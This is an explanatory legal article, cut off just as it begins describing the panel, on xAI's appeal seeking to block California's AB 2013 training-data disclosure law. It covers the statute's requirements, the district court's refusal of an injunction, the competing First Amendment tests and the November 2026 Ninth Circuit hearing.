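# The Ninth Circuit hearing on xAI's challenge to California's AI training-data disclosure law

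## What is xAI asking the Ninth Circuit to do?

On 18 November 2026 three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, heard arguments in *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*. xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, wants the court to stop California from enforcing a law called AB 2013 while the company's lawsuit against that law goes on. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

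xAI is asking the Ninth Circuit for temporary protection from AB 2013, a California law that was enacted in 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI (systems, such as chatbots, that produce text, images or other content) to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, ranging from the sources of the data to whether it includes personal information. In March a federal trial judge refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. The panel has to decide only whether to grant the temporary protection, and the question of whether the law is constitutional will come later.

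### The parties and the claims

The plaintiff, X.AI LLC, makes the chatbot Grok. It now also goes by SpaceXAI, the name used in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The defendant is Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued in his official capacity. A state can generally refuse to be sued in federal court, so challengers usually sue the official who would enforce the law. This lets them seek an order against that official, but not money.

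The company set out three claims in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026):

- First Amendment: AB 2013 is compelled speech, because it makes xAI publish facts about its models that the company would rather keep to itself.
- Takings: the law destroys xAI's trade secrets by forcing them into the open, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without paying for it.
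- Vagueness: the law gives developers so little idea of how much they must publish that it denies them due process under the Fourteenth Amendment.

xAI brings the first two claims "as applied", meaning that the law is unconstitutional in xAI's own case. It brings the vagueness claim both ways, as applied and "on its face", which would make the law invalid for everybody.

It is not entirely clear how far an injunction would reach. The motion's cover page describes an action "seeking statewide relief", and the order xAI requested would bar Bonta's office from enforcing AB 2013, with no mention of particular companies. Popular AI, however, describes the request on appeal as one to block enforcement against xAI. The court may be able to grant only the narrower version, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions broader than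 the plaintiffs need for complete relief. A win for xAI might therefore leave every other developer still subject to the law.

### How the case got here

xAI sued three days before the law took effect. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* gives the dates of the trial-court filings. For the appeal there is CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a case page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law.

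| Date | Step | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 December 2025 | xAI files its complaint | PPC Land |
| 16 January 2026 | xAI moves for a preliminary injunction | xAI |
| 2 February | California files its opposition | PPC Land |
| 9 February | xAI replies | PPC Land |
| 4 March | Judge Jesus Bernal denies the injunction | Popular AI |
| 17 March | xAI appeals (No. 26-1591) | CAIDP |
| 14 May | xAI files its opening brief | Popular AI |
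| 15 July | California files its brief | Popular AI |
| 22 July | Deadline for amicus briefs, from people and groups outside the case | CAIDP |
| 4 September | xAI files its reply brief | Popular AI |
| 18 November | The panel hears argument | Popular AI |

Accounts of the case differ on a few details. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) dates the denial to Thursday 5 March, a day later than most, and CAIDP dates the opening brief to 15 May. More confusingly, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), an otherwise careful guide to the doctrine, places the suit in the Northern District of California. The caption on xAI's own motion shows that the suit is in the Central District, where Bernal sits.

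After xAI appealed, Bernal paused the trial court proceedings, including evidence gathering and trial preparation, until the appeal ends. AB 2013 has stayed in force, so xAI has had the same duty to publish as its competitors since New Year's Day.

xAI has already posted a disclosure. It told the trial court it feared that California would pursue it "for failing to provide sufficiently detailed disclosures". So the injunction would mostly protect xAI from having to disclose more.

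### The test for a preliminary injunction

A preliminary injunction is a court order that stops a law from being enforced while the lawsuit is still being decided. Judges treat it as an exceptional remedy, since it ties a state's hands before anyone has proved the state wrong. The Supreme Court gave the modern test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over whales and naval sonar. The party asking for the order must show four things:

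1. It is likely to win the case in the end ("likely to succeed on the merits").
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later victory could not undo.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides tips in its favour.
4. The order would be in the public interest.

When the defendant is a government, courts usually treat the last two factors, the balance of hardships and the public interest, as one, because the government's interest is the public interest. The Ninth Circuit also lets a party that raises "serious questions" on the merits, but doesn't show likely success, get an injunction if the hardships tip sharply in its favor. In its motion, xAI argued that it met the higher standard of likely success.

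xAI made three arguments that the law would cause it irreparable harm. First, courts presume that losing a constitutional right, even briefly, is irreparable. Second, a trade secret cannot become secret again once it is published. Third, xAI could never recover from the state the cost of locating and cataloguing years of dataset information. xAI dealt with the remaining factors quickly, arguing that if the law is probably unconstitutional, suspending it deprives California of nothing it was entitled to, and the public has no interest in its enforcement.

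Nearly all of this depends on the first factor, likely success on the merits. The presumption about constitutional rights helps only a plaintiff who has shown that the law probably violates one. The trade-secret argument looks more independent, and it would be strong if AB 2013 forced xAI to post valuable secrets on a public website, but the parties dispute whether it does. California's lawyers say the law calls for high-level descriptions and that xAI has yet to identify a specific secret it would have to reveal. Only the compliance costs don't depend on the merits, and it is hard to imagine a court suspending a state law for those alone. Bernal also relied on the first factor in his refusal, finding that xAI had not shown likely success on any of its three claims.

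### What the appeals court can and cannot settle

In federal court, a losing party normally can't appeal until there is a final judgment. Congress made an exception for orders that grant or refuse injunctions, which is why the case reached the Ninth Circuit within three months of the complaint.

The panel reviews Judge Bernal's decision for "abuse of discretion". It largely defers to his weighing of the hardships and accepts his findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. But it decides questions of law without deferring to him, and applying the wrong legal rule counts as an abuse of discretion.

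xAI's opening brief called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*), but some of the alleged flaws are much easier to challenge on appeal than others. Which First Amendment test governs AB 2013 is a question of law, which the panel decides without deferring to Bernal. Whether xAI offered enough evidence that its dataset information is secret and valuable depends more on the record, and Bernal had criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Even a legal error would not guarantee an injunction. The panel could send the case back for Bernal to apply the right test, or it could leave his order in place if it concludes that xAI would probably lose under that test too.

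If the panel affirms, it will have held that xAI did not earn emergency relief on an early record of briefs and written declarations, not that AB 2013 is constitutional. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* made the same point about the March ruling. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that Bernal's order recognized "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free-speech claim once the case had developed further. A win for xAI on appeal would suspend enforcement until final judgment, but California could still prevail at the end.

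Although the decision would be interim, if the panel publishes an opinion saying which First Amendment test applies to a law like this one, it will set a lasting precedent that trial judges across the circuit, including Bernal, must follow. This is also why outside groups took an interest. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed an amicus brief for California with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, told the court that its reasoning, and not only the result, would shape the law on AI governance.

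### The three First Amendment tests

A law that makes a company publish something regulates the company's speech, and a court has to decide how strictly to review it. Three standards of review could apply here, and they differ enough that choosing one often comes close to deciding the case.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test, and laws rarely survive it. It applies by default to laws that dictate the content of speech. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Narrow tailoring means, roughly, that the law burdens no more speech than the goal demands. North Carolina, for example, once required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what percentage of past collections had gone to charity. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), partly because the state could have published the figures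 itself. xAI understandably relies on *Riley*, since the Court applied full First Amendment protection even though the required statement was factual and useful to donors.

The other two tests apply only to commercial speech, which is speech tied to a commercial transaction. Advertising is the core example, and one of the main disputes in the appeal is what else counts.

The Central Hudson test, named after a 1980 case about an electric utility's advertisements, is a form of intermediate scrutiny. If the speech is truthful and concerns something lawful, the government must show that its interest is substantial, that the rule directly advances that interest, and that the rule is no more extensive than necessary. For example, federal law used to forbid brewers to print alcohol content on beer labels, for fear that they would compete on strength. In *Rubin v. Coors Brewing* (1995), the Supreme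 Court accepted that preventing such "strength wars" was a substantial interest, but it struck down the ban because, with so many exceptions and contrary rules, the ban could do little to prevent them.

If the law instead *requires* the brewer to print the alcohol content, Zauderer review applies, the most lenient of the three. A required commercial disclosure passes if it is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial state interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws reviewed this way survive. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's comparisons for AB 2013 include labels for alcohol, food ingredients, and the country of origin of meat.

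The test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require him to disclose this. Because the advertisement was misleading, some judges and companies, including xAI, think the lenient test should apply only to disclosures that correct a deception. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that the Ninth Circuit has already rejected that limit.

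xAI argues for strict scrutiny, but says AB 2013 would also fail intermediate scrutiny because the law helps competitors and does little for consumers. California wants a more lenient test than either. Its July brief called the summaries "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). An amicus brief from the Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, also favours a relaxed standard for laws that give people accurate information about products, according to the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, declined to apply Zauderer, and used Central Hudson, the intermediate test.

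## What does California's training-data law require?

Which of those tests fits AB 2013 depends partly on what the law requires a company to publish. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) is about two pages long and is now sections 3110 and 3111 of the state's Civil Code. Section 3110 contains the definitions, and section 3111 contains the duty to publish, the twelve topics and the exemptions. Neither section sets a penalty or defines the law's most important phrase, "high-level summary".

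### Who has to publish, and when

A developer is a person, partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency that "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system for use by members of the public. A company's affiliates and a hospital's medical staff don't count as the public, so the law doesn't cover a model that a firm builds only for its own group. The law also applies only to generative AI, so a program that only scores loan applications would not trigger it.

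The words "substantially modifies" extend the law to companies that build on other people's models. A substantial modification is a new version, release or other update that "materially changes" what a system can do or how well it does it. This includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialized set of data. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's free model to draft legal letters and offers it to the public is therefore also a developer.

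The law is less clear on whether that startup must also describe the data used to train the original model. Section 3111 opens by referring to data "used by the developer", which suggests that the startup must describe only the data it used itself. But the required summary must cover the datasets used in developing the system, and that phrase doesn't specify who used them.

The law also uses "train" more broadly than ordinary technical usage does, to include testing and validating. Data that a company used only to check a model's answers therefore counts as training data.

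The first summaries were due on 1 January 2026. Since then, a developer has had to post one on its own website each time before it releases a system, or a substantial modification of one, to the public in California. The law covers anything released on or after 1 January 2022, whether free or paid. xAI launched the first Grok in November 2023, so the cut-off date exempts none of its models. For a company that updates its models every few weeks, the duty is nearly continuous, and the company must decide, at least at first, whether each update is big enough to be "material".

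### The twelve topics

In plain words, the summary must cover:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose.
3. How many data points the datasets contain. *General ranges are allowed, and so are estimates for datasets that keep changing.*
4. What types of data points they contain. For labeled data this means the types of labels, and for unlabeled data only the "general characteristics".
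5. Whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or whether all of it is in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.
7. Whether they include personal information.
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning information about groups of consumers with the individual identities removed.
9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose.
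10. When the data was collected, with a notice if collection is still going on.
11. When the developer first used the datasets in building the system.
12. Whether development involved synthetic data, which is artificial data generated to resemble real data. The developer may explain why it needed this, but doesn't have to.

About half of these topics call for little more than a yes or a no. Topic 7 is broad because its definition of personal information comes from California's main consumer privacy law and covers browsing history, location data and inferences about a person's preferences. The definition excludes some information that is already public, which matters for text scraped from the open web. Topic 3 is the only one where the statute expressly permits ranges or estimates, so a developer that gives approximate dates under topics 10 and 11 has to rely on the general idea of a "high-level"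 summary.

The list of twelve topics is a minimum, because the statute introduces it with "including, but not limited to." Nearly identical wording makes the summary only one part of the "documentation" a developer must post. The statute doesn't indicate what else might belong in that documentation. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained about this wording while the bill was pending, and xAI's vagueness claim now draws on the same uncertainty.

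### What a developer can keep to itself

None of the twelve topics requires a developer to release the datasets or list individual works. CAIDP points out that they also don't cover source code or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In Popular AI's example, an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing may learn of a source and a collection period to check, but will not find a searchable catalogue.

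The law also lets developers keep their training methods private, a point supporters stressed. In testimony published in *California’s Training Data Transparency Act moves to Senate floor*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, complained that citizens know more about what goes into a pack of gum than into an AI model. It argued that generative models mostly share the same data and differ because of the ingenuity that goes into training them. If so, a summary of the data gives rivals little. The industry replied that choosing the data is a large part of that ingenuity. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that the selection of datasets "is itself proprietary", KQED reported.

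The bill's drafters changed its text because of that worry. The original version required "a description of each dataset". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 30 April 2024, warned that competitors might combine these descriptions and infer exactly what went into a model, even if no single description revealed anything proprietary. It proposed requiring "a high-level summary of the datasets" instead. This change is good evidence that a developer may describe its datasets in groups.

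Legislators did not add an exemption for trade secrets to AB 2013. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) contrasts this with SB 53, a 2025 California law on the safety practices of the largest AI developers, which lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. Under AB 2013, companies can protect trade secrets only by writing a general summary, so their protection depends on how general the law allows the summary to be.

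### Exemptions

Three kinds of generative AI system are exempt:

- Systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure "security and integrity". Under the privacy law's definition, this means work such as detecting security breaches, resisting fraud and other illegal acts, and protecting people's physical safety.
- Systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in the national airspace.
- Systems developed for national security, military or defense purposes and made available only to a federal entity.

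The exemptions are narrow. A general chatbot that is good at finding software flaws doesn't qualify for the security exemption, because security is not its sole purpose. A company that builds a special version of its model for the Pentagon can keep that version's data private, but must still provide a summary for the version it offers to the public. xAI nevertheless cites the exemptions as a sign that the law discriminates between speakers.

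The law does not exempt small developers, whether size is measured by revenue, number of users or computing power. SB 53, by comparison, applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The training-data law also has no general exemption for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A hobbyist who fine-tunes one and puts the result online for Californians seems to have the same duty as xAI, though the attorney general probably wouldn't pursue many hobbyists.

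### Enforcement and penalties

AB 2013 contains no enforcement clause, so the state has to rely on another law to enforce it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, enforcement would "likely occur on the basis of California's Unfair Competition Law", and Sokhansanj expects the same. That law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Because it covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can treat a breach of almost any other law as a violation of the Unfair Competition Law, so failing to post an adequate summary could qualify.

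The attorney general, district attorneys, and some city and county lawyers can sue under it. A court can order the company to comply and to return money it gained through the violation. In a case brought by a public prosecutor, the court can also impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If the company then intentionally violates the court's order, the maximum penalty rises to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

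No court has had to decide what counts as one violation when a developer breaks AB 2013. A missing summary might be a single violation, and a $2,500 penalty is trivial for an AI company. If a court instead counted every Californian who used the product, a million users would bring the theoretical maximum to $2.5 billion. That total is very unlikely, because judges must consider factors such as the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's wealth. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual marketing communications as violations, at $1,250 each, under the Unfair Competition Law and a companion statute on false advertising.

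Private individuals can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only if they lost money or property because of the violation, and they can't collect civil penalties. A paying subscriber might be able to show such a loss, but it would be much harder for an artist who only suspects that a model was trained on their work. Business groups asked the legislature to rule out private suits, which was unnecessary according to the committee's analysis. Although AB 2013 counts government agencies as developers, California courts have held that public agencies can't be sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which leaves a gap in enforcement.

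The state's budget papers also suggest enforcement through the Unfair Competition Law. According to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2025), the governor proposed funding one position at the state Department of Justice for AB 2013, at $340,000 in 2025–26 and $329,000 a year afterwards. The money would come from the Unfair Competition Law Fund, which collects penalties from earlier cases and pays for consumer protection investigations and prosecutions. The fund had a projected balance of $361.8 million, but one position is not much for checking the summaries of every generative AI developer with users in California. The legislature had passed AB 2013 as a bill with no cost to the state.

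Attorney General Bonta has also announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. But when Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026, Bonta had neither enforced AB 2013 nor issued guidance on how detailed a summary must be.

### What the bill was for, and how it changed

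Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 31 January 2024. In Sacramento, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside group that brings the idea to a legislator, but the committee analyses describe this bill as "author-sponsored", meaning it was officially Irwin's own. The founders of the Transparency Coalition testified for it and suggested changes to the text, according to the coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk*.

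Irwin presented the law as a consumer measure, saying people would use the summaries to decide whether to trust an AI product, compare it with competitors, and work around its shortcomings. The Assembly committee similarly argued that Californians could not make informed choices about AI products without knowing what data went into them.

Other supporters had different aims for the bill. Concept Art Association, which represents artists, called it a "first stone on the path to protection" against the way AI companies acquire data. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, hoped it would help expose illegally or unethically sourced datasets. The California Labor Federation was concerned that workers might be hired and evaluated using systems trained on biased data. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024), the analysis for a June hearing, transparency would help identify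 bias, address false outputs, and reveal privacy and copyright problems.

A summary of this kind serves some of those aims better than others. Customers can learn from it that a model was trained on personal information, but not whether their own was included. Oakland Privacy supported the bill but warned that without rules on format, the disclosures might be "virtually useless to anyone but a highly trained engineer". The final law has no such rules, as Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) notes.

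Legislators expanded the bill and then cut it back. The table compares the introduced text, from LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), with the April version that the Assembly committee analyzed and with the final law.

| | January 2024 | April 2024 | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems | All AI | All AI | Generative AI released since 2022 |
| Form | Description of each dataset | Description of each dataset | High-level summary of the datasets |
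| Number of data points | Not required | Required, with estimates for changing datasets | Required, but ranges are enough |
| Content of the data | Definition of each category | The same, plus formats and sample values | Types of data points |
| Cleaning and processing | Not required | Description | Whether it happened, and why |
| Dates of use | First and last | First and last | First only |
| Exemptions | None | Security | Security, aircraft, national security |

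The sample values were probably the most revealing item on the list, since a developer would have had to publish actual examples from its data. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024) show that the Senate removed them in August, when it also limited the bill to generative AI.

One late change helped companies with old models but hurt xAI. The June draft had a more lenient rule for systems already available before 2025. Their developers could rely on information "reasonably available" to them, and if they couldn't find enough, they could describe how they had searched. The August version replaced this rule, which would have covered early versions of Grok, with the 2022 cut-off.

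The Chamber of Commerce and its allies also wanted the bill to cover only high-risk systems and objected to counting testing and fine-tuning as training, but lawmakers accepted neither position. Still, the narrowing that did occur seems to have ended opposition in the legislature. The Assembly passed the broader bill by 56 votes to 8 in May, according to Plural Policy's *AB 2013* (2024). In late August the Senate approved the final version 38–0 and the Assembly agreed 75–0. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024.

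## Why did the district court refuse to block the law?

Judge Bernal refused to block AB 2013 because he could not tell from the early record whether xAI was likely to win. He thought the company had a real chance on its free-speech claim, but he counted the gaps in the evidence against it. xAI argues on appeal that he should have counted them against California.

Bernal heard argument on 23 February 2026, asked the state for a further filing, and ruled on 4 March. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, published long extracts from the ruling in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

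Two of xAI's three claims failed fairly quickly, but the free-speech claim was much closer. The takings claim failed because xAI had not described its trade secrets specifically enough to show that it had any. The vagueness claim failed because Judge Bernal thought the law's phrase "high-level summary" was probably clear enough when followed by a list of topics, and he wanted more evidence on the remaining ambiguities.

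### Could xAI sue before anyone had enforced the law?

California argued that xAI had no standing, which is the right to bring a case in federal court. A plaintiff must show an actual or threatened injury that the defendant causes and that a court order could fix. Attorney General Bonta's office had taken no action against xAI, so the company had to show a credible threat of future enforcement.

xAI's own disclosure made it somewhat harder to show a credible threat of enforcement. The company posted it on 30 December, the day after suing, and described it as high-level and free of trade secrets. If that disclosure satisfied the law, xAI faced no such threat. According to PPC Land, Bernal found a credible threat anyway, because xAI had complied only partially and clearly wanted to disclose nothing more, while the state would not disavow enforcement against it. Under Ninth Circuit precedent,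 that kind of refusal was enough to show a credible threat.

California seems to have had a last chance to give the assurance. Just before the ruling, xAI complained that the state had answered a court order without properly saying whether it planned any enforcement action (Weld, 2026, *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law*). If the state had declared xAI's posted summary adequate, it could probably have gotten much of the case dismissed. But it would also have shown every other developer how little they could publish and still comply, so the state's silence is understandable.

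The silence is hard to reconcile with California's argument that the law requires only general descriptions. xAI can reasonably ask why its own general description wasn't enough. The summary may be too thin even under the state's modest reading of the law, but the state hasn't taken that position either.

### From strict scrutiny to Central Hudson

On the First Amendment claim, Bernal began close to xAI's position. He relied on *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law on drug-price disclosures and distinguished between making a company report to the government and making it address the public directly. AB 2013 does the latter by requiring developers to post the summaries on their own websites. Such a law dictates the content of speech, so courts generally apply strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial.

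California therefore needed the summaries to count as commercial speech, but they don't look much like the usual examples. Following *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), courts often ask whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A training-data summary does refer to a product, but it isn't an advertisement, and xAI argues that publishing one would hurt its business.

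Bernal, again following the Oregon decision, treated the *Bolger* factors as guideposts that matter less outside advertising. He asked instead whether the law gives people information about an "actual or potential" commercial transaction. He found that it probably does, because people can use the summaries to choose between competing AI models. For example, a consumer might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical or scientific data before relying on it.

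xAI had argued that California's real target was the opinions its models express. It quoted a Senate staff analysis of the bill that referred to "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases", and it said the state hoped to change what the models produce by exposing what goes into them. Bernal replied that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and not from any legislator or from the statute. Some people may avoid a model because they think its training data is politically slanted, but in his view customers are entitled to choose on that basis.

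This is mostly persuasive, though the Labor Federation was not xAI's only evidence. Its motion also quoted another phrase from the same analysis, "identify and mitigate biases", as the law's purpose. A better answer is that AB 2013's list of twelve topics doesn't require developers to report on bias, as LawAI, a legal research group, points out.

Three weeks after the ruling, xAI's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take up the Oregon case. Their *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) said that Bernal "felt bound" by the Ninth Circuit's broad definition of commercial speech. That is probably fair, since a trial judge has to follow circuit precedent. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ordinarily has to follow it too, so on this point xAI mostly has to persuade the panel that AB 2013 differs from the Oregon law.

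After classifying the summaries as commercial speech, Bernal had to choose between Zauderer review and the Central Hudson test. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the required information factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy most of the Zauderer test. But he declined to apply Zauderer because the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside misleading advertising. He cited *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010), where the Court upheld required disclosures in bankruptcy lawyers' advertisements under Zauderer but noted that it had once used Central Hudson for advertising statements that were not inherently misleading. AB 2013 doesn't concern advertising, so Bernal considered it "even further afield" and chose Central Hudson.

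A recent case may have encouraged his caution. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had refused to block a California disclosure law for social media companies. That judge had relied on *Zauderer*, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

In this part of the ruling, Bernal wrote that xAI "contends" that *Zauderer* supplies the right standard, which is puzzling because a company attacking a disclosure law has no reason to ask for the most lenient test. xAI asked for strict scrutiny in its injunction motion, which never cited *Zauderer*, and LawAI describes the company as trying to narrow that doctrine. PPC Land calls *Zauderer* the stricter test, a confusion it may have picked up from the order. Bernal's mistake, if it is one, doesn't seem to have affected the result.

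The choice of Central Hudson left Bernal with more to decide. Under Zauderer, his stated inclination would have come close to defeating xAI's free-speech claim. Central Hudson gives a judge more room to ask whether the legislature demanded too much, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note, and Bernal didn't think he could answer that question yet.

### Useful information and "consumer curiosity"

xAI had told Bernal it was "far from clear" that its dataset information was of any value to consumers. He was unimpressed. It "strains credulity", he wrote, to suggest that no consumer could evaluate xAI's models better by reviewing information about their training data.

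That is an easy standard for California to meet, and Bernal seems to have recognized this. Information can be useful to somebody without giving the state a substantial reason to make a company disclose it. xAI's Supreme Court brief gives the good example of how Hermès decides which customers may buy a Birkin bag. Shoppers would surely like to know, but few people would think the state has an important interest in telling them. Bernal accepted that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a substantial interest.

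Oregon overcame this obstacle because the Ninth Circuit found that its interest went beyond transparency for its own sake. Drug purchasers, for example, could use the disclosures as leverage in negotiations with manufacturers. Bernal thought further litigation might show that California also had an interest beyond curiosity, but he wrote that this "simply remains to be seen."

The judge also left open whether the law was suitably tailored to its goal. Further evidence might show that high-level summaries do little to help consumers make important decisions, or that California could have achieved its goal by requiring less disclosure.

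### A "distinct possibility" but not a likelihood

Bernal concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" under Central Hudson but had not shown a likelihood. Courts don't put a number on either phrase, but someone who gave xAI a 35% chance of winning could agree with both findings. An injunction normally requires likely success, so xAI's failure to show it was enough to defeat the motion on this claim.

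The court's "distinct possibility" of winning sounds like the "serious questions" that sometimes support an injunction in the Ninth Circuit. xAI's motion didn't seek an injunction on that basis, which would have been difficult because the hardships would have had to tip sharply in the company's favor. How badly the law would hurt xAI depends a good deal on whether the company has secrets to lose, and Bernal had found its evidence on that too general.

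### Who had to fill the gaps in the record?

Up to this point, the ruling reads like the work of a judge who wanted more evidence. A judge who lacks evidence must still rule for one side, and the burden of proof determines which. Suppose neither side has shown whether a shorter list of topics would serve consumers just as well. On that record, xAI loses if it must prove that the law demands too much, but looks likely to win the case if California must prove that the law does not.

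Bernal was not consistent about which side had the burden of proof. In setting out the Central Hudson test, he wrote that "the State must establish" that the law meets it. But he then wrote that litigation might "demonstrate the limited utility" of the summaries, which only xAI would want to show. He denied relief because the information before him was "insufficient" to conclude that xAI would probably win, so in practice the lack of evidence counted against xAI.

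xAI attacked this in its opening brief. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company argued that consumer curiosity was the only interest California had asserted and that Bernal himself had acknowledged it was not enough. He then denied the injunction, in xAI's telling, on speculation that the state might someday justify the law for some reason nobody had yet identified.

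Precedent strongly supports the underlying legal point. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), a small religious group wanted to keep using a hallucinogenic tea in its ceremonies. The trial judge found the evidence about the tea's dangers roughly balanced and granted the group a preliminary injunction. The federal government argued that a tie should go against the party seeking the injunction. The Supreme Court rejected that argument without dissent, holding that the burdens at this stage "track the burdens at trial". The government would have to justify its position at trial, so it had to do so at the injunction stage too. *O Centro* involved a religious freedom statute, but the Court drew the rule from *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), a free speech case.

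The Ninth Circuit applied the same rule in *Thalheimer v. City of San Diego* (2011), a campaign finance case. The challenger must first plausibly claim that the law infringes its speech, and then the government must justify the law. xAI surely met the first requirement, since Bernal himself treated AB 2013 as a requirement to speak directly to the public.

*Winter*, the 2008 case that set the modern injunction test, puts the burden of showing likely success on whoever wants the injunction. This doesn't conflict with *O Centro*. xAI has to persuade the court that it will probably win, and it can do this by pointing out that California will have to justify the law at trial and has not yet done so. The judges in *Thalheimer*, decided three years after *Winter*, applied both rules together.

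This objection helps xAI only on the free-speech claim. On the takings claim, the burden falls on the company, because anyone who says the state took their property has to prove that there was property to take. Bloomberg Law quotes Bernal's remark that xAI's generalizations made it hard to find that the company had carried its "heavy burden". That criticism fits the takings claim much better than the First Amendment claim.

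California's best response is probably that it has already met its burden. The Supreme Court has allowed states to defend limits on commercial speech with "simple common sense" as well as studies, notably in *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995). The Ninth Circuit did much the same in the Oregon case, where the state, as xAI complains, had no empirical evidence that price transparency lowers drug prices. Bernal's remark about straining credulity is also a common-sense judgment.

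Under *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), California can meet the tailoring requirement by showing a reasonable fit between the law and its goal, even if a less burdensome option existed. The state can point to the text of AB 2013, which requires summaries instead of datasets and allows ranges instead of exact counts. That argument is harder to make because Bernal had the same text and still wasn't ready to say that the law met the requirement.

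xAI did put some evidence on its side of the scale. Its motion cited a sworn declaration to support the argument that consumers lack the expertise to judge a model from the sources or sizes of its datasets. This is hardly conclusive, since a hospital or a bank choosing an AI system may have plenty of expertise. But if California has the burden, it needs an answer to such evidence, and the possibility that one will emerge later is not an answer.

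xAI has been less careful in describing what Bernal decided. In March it told the Supreme Court that he had considered a theoretical use for the information "enough for California to clear intermediate scrutiny". By May its complaint was that California had not justified the law and Bernal had let the state off. The May version is closer to the ruling, because Bernal never found that AB 2013 passes Central Hudson. Still, it was an exaggeration to say that nobody had identified the state's reason. Bernal described it when he classified the speech: the summaries help people decide which AI model to use and whether to rely on it. xAI calls that mere curiosity, but whether the label fits is part of what the parties are fighting about.

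xAI is probably right about the burden of proof, but how much that helps depends on which test the panel uses. Under Central Hudson, California would have to defend the law's tailoring with the thin record from February, supplemented by common sense. The state would also carry the burden under Zauderer, the test Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology asked the panel to apply. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), another appeal over a refused preliminary injunction, the Supreme Court ruled against California partly because the state had not proved that a notice it required at unlicensed pregnancy centers was justified. But California would have much less to prove about AB 2013 under Zauderer, and Bernal has said he might be inclined to accept most of it.

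## What happened at the November 2026 hearing?

On 18 November, Judge Johnnie Rawlinson said that xAI had the burden of proving that California's request for information was unreasonable. If one of her two colleagues agrees, xAI will very probably lose. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, and a judge who hears no good answer could vote for xAI.

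### The panel

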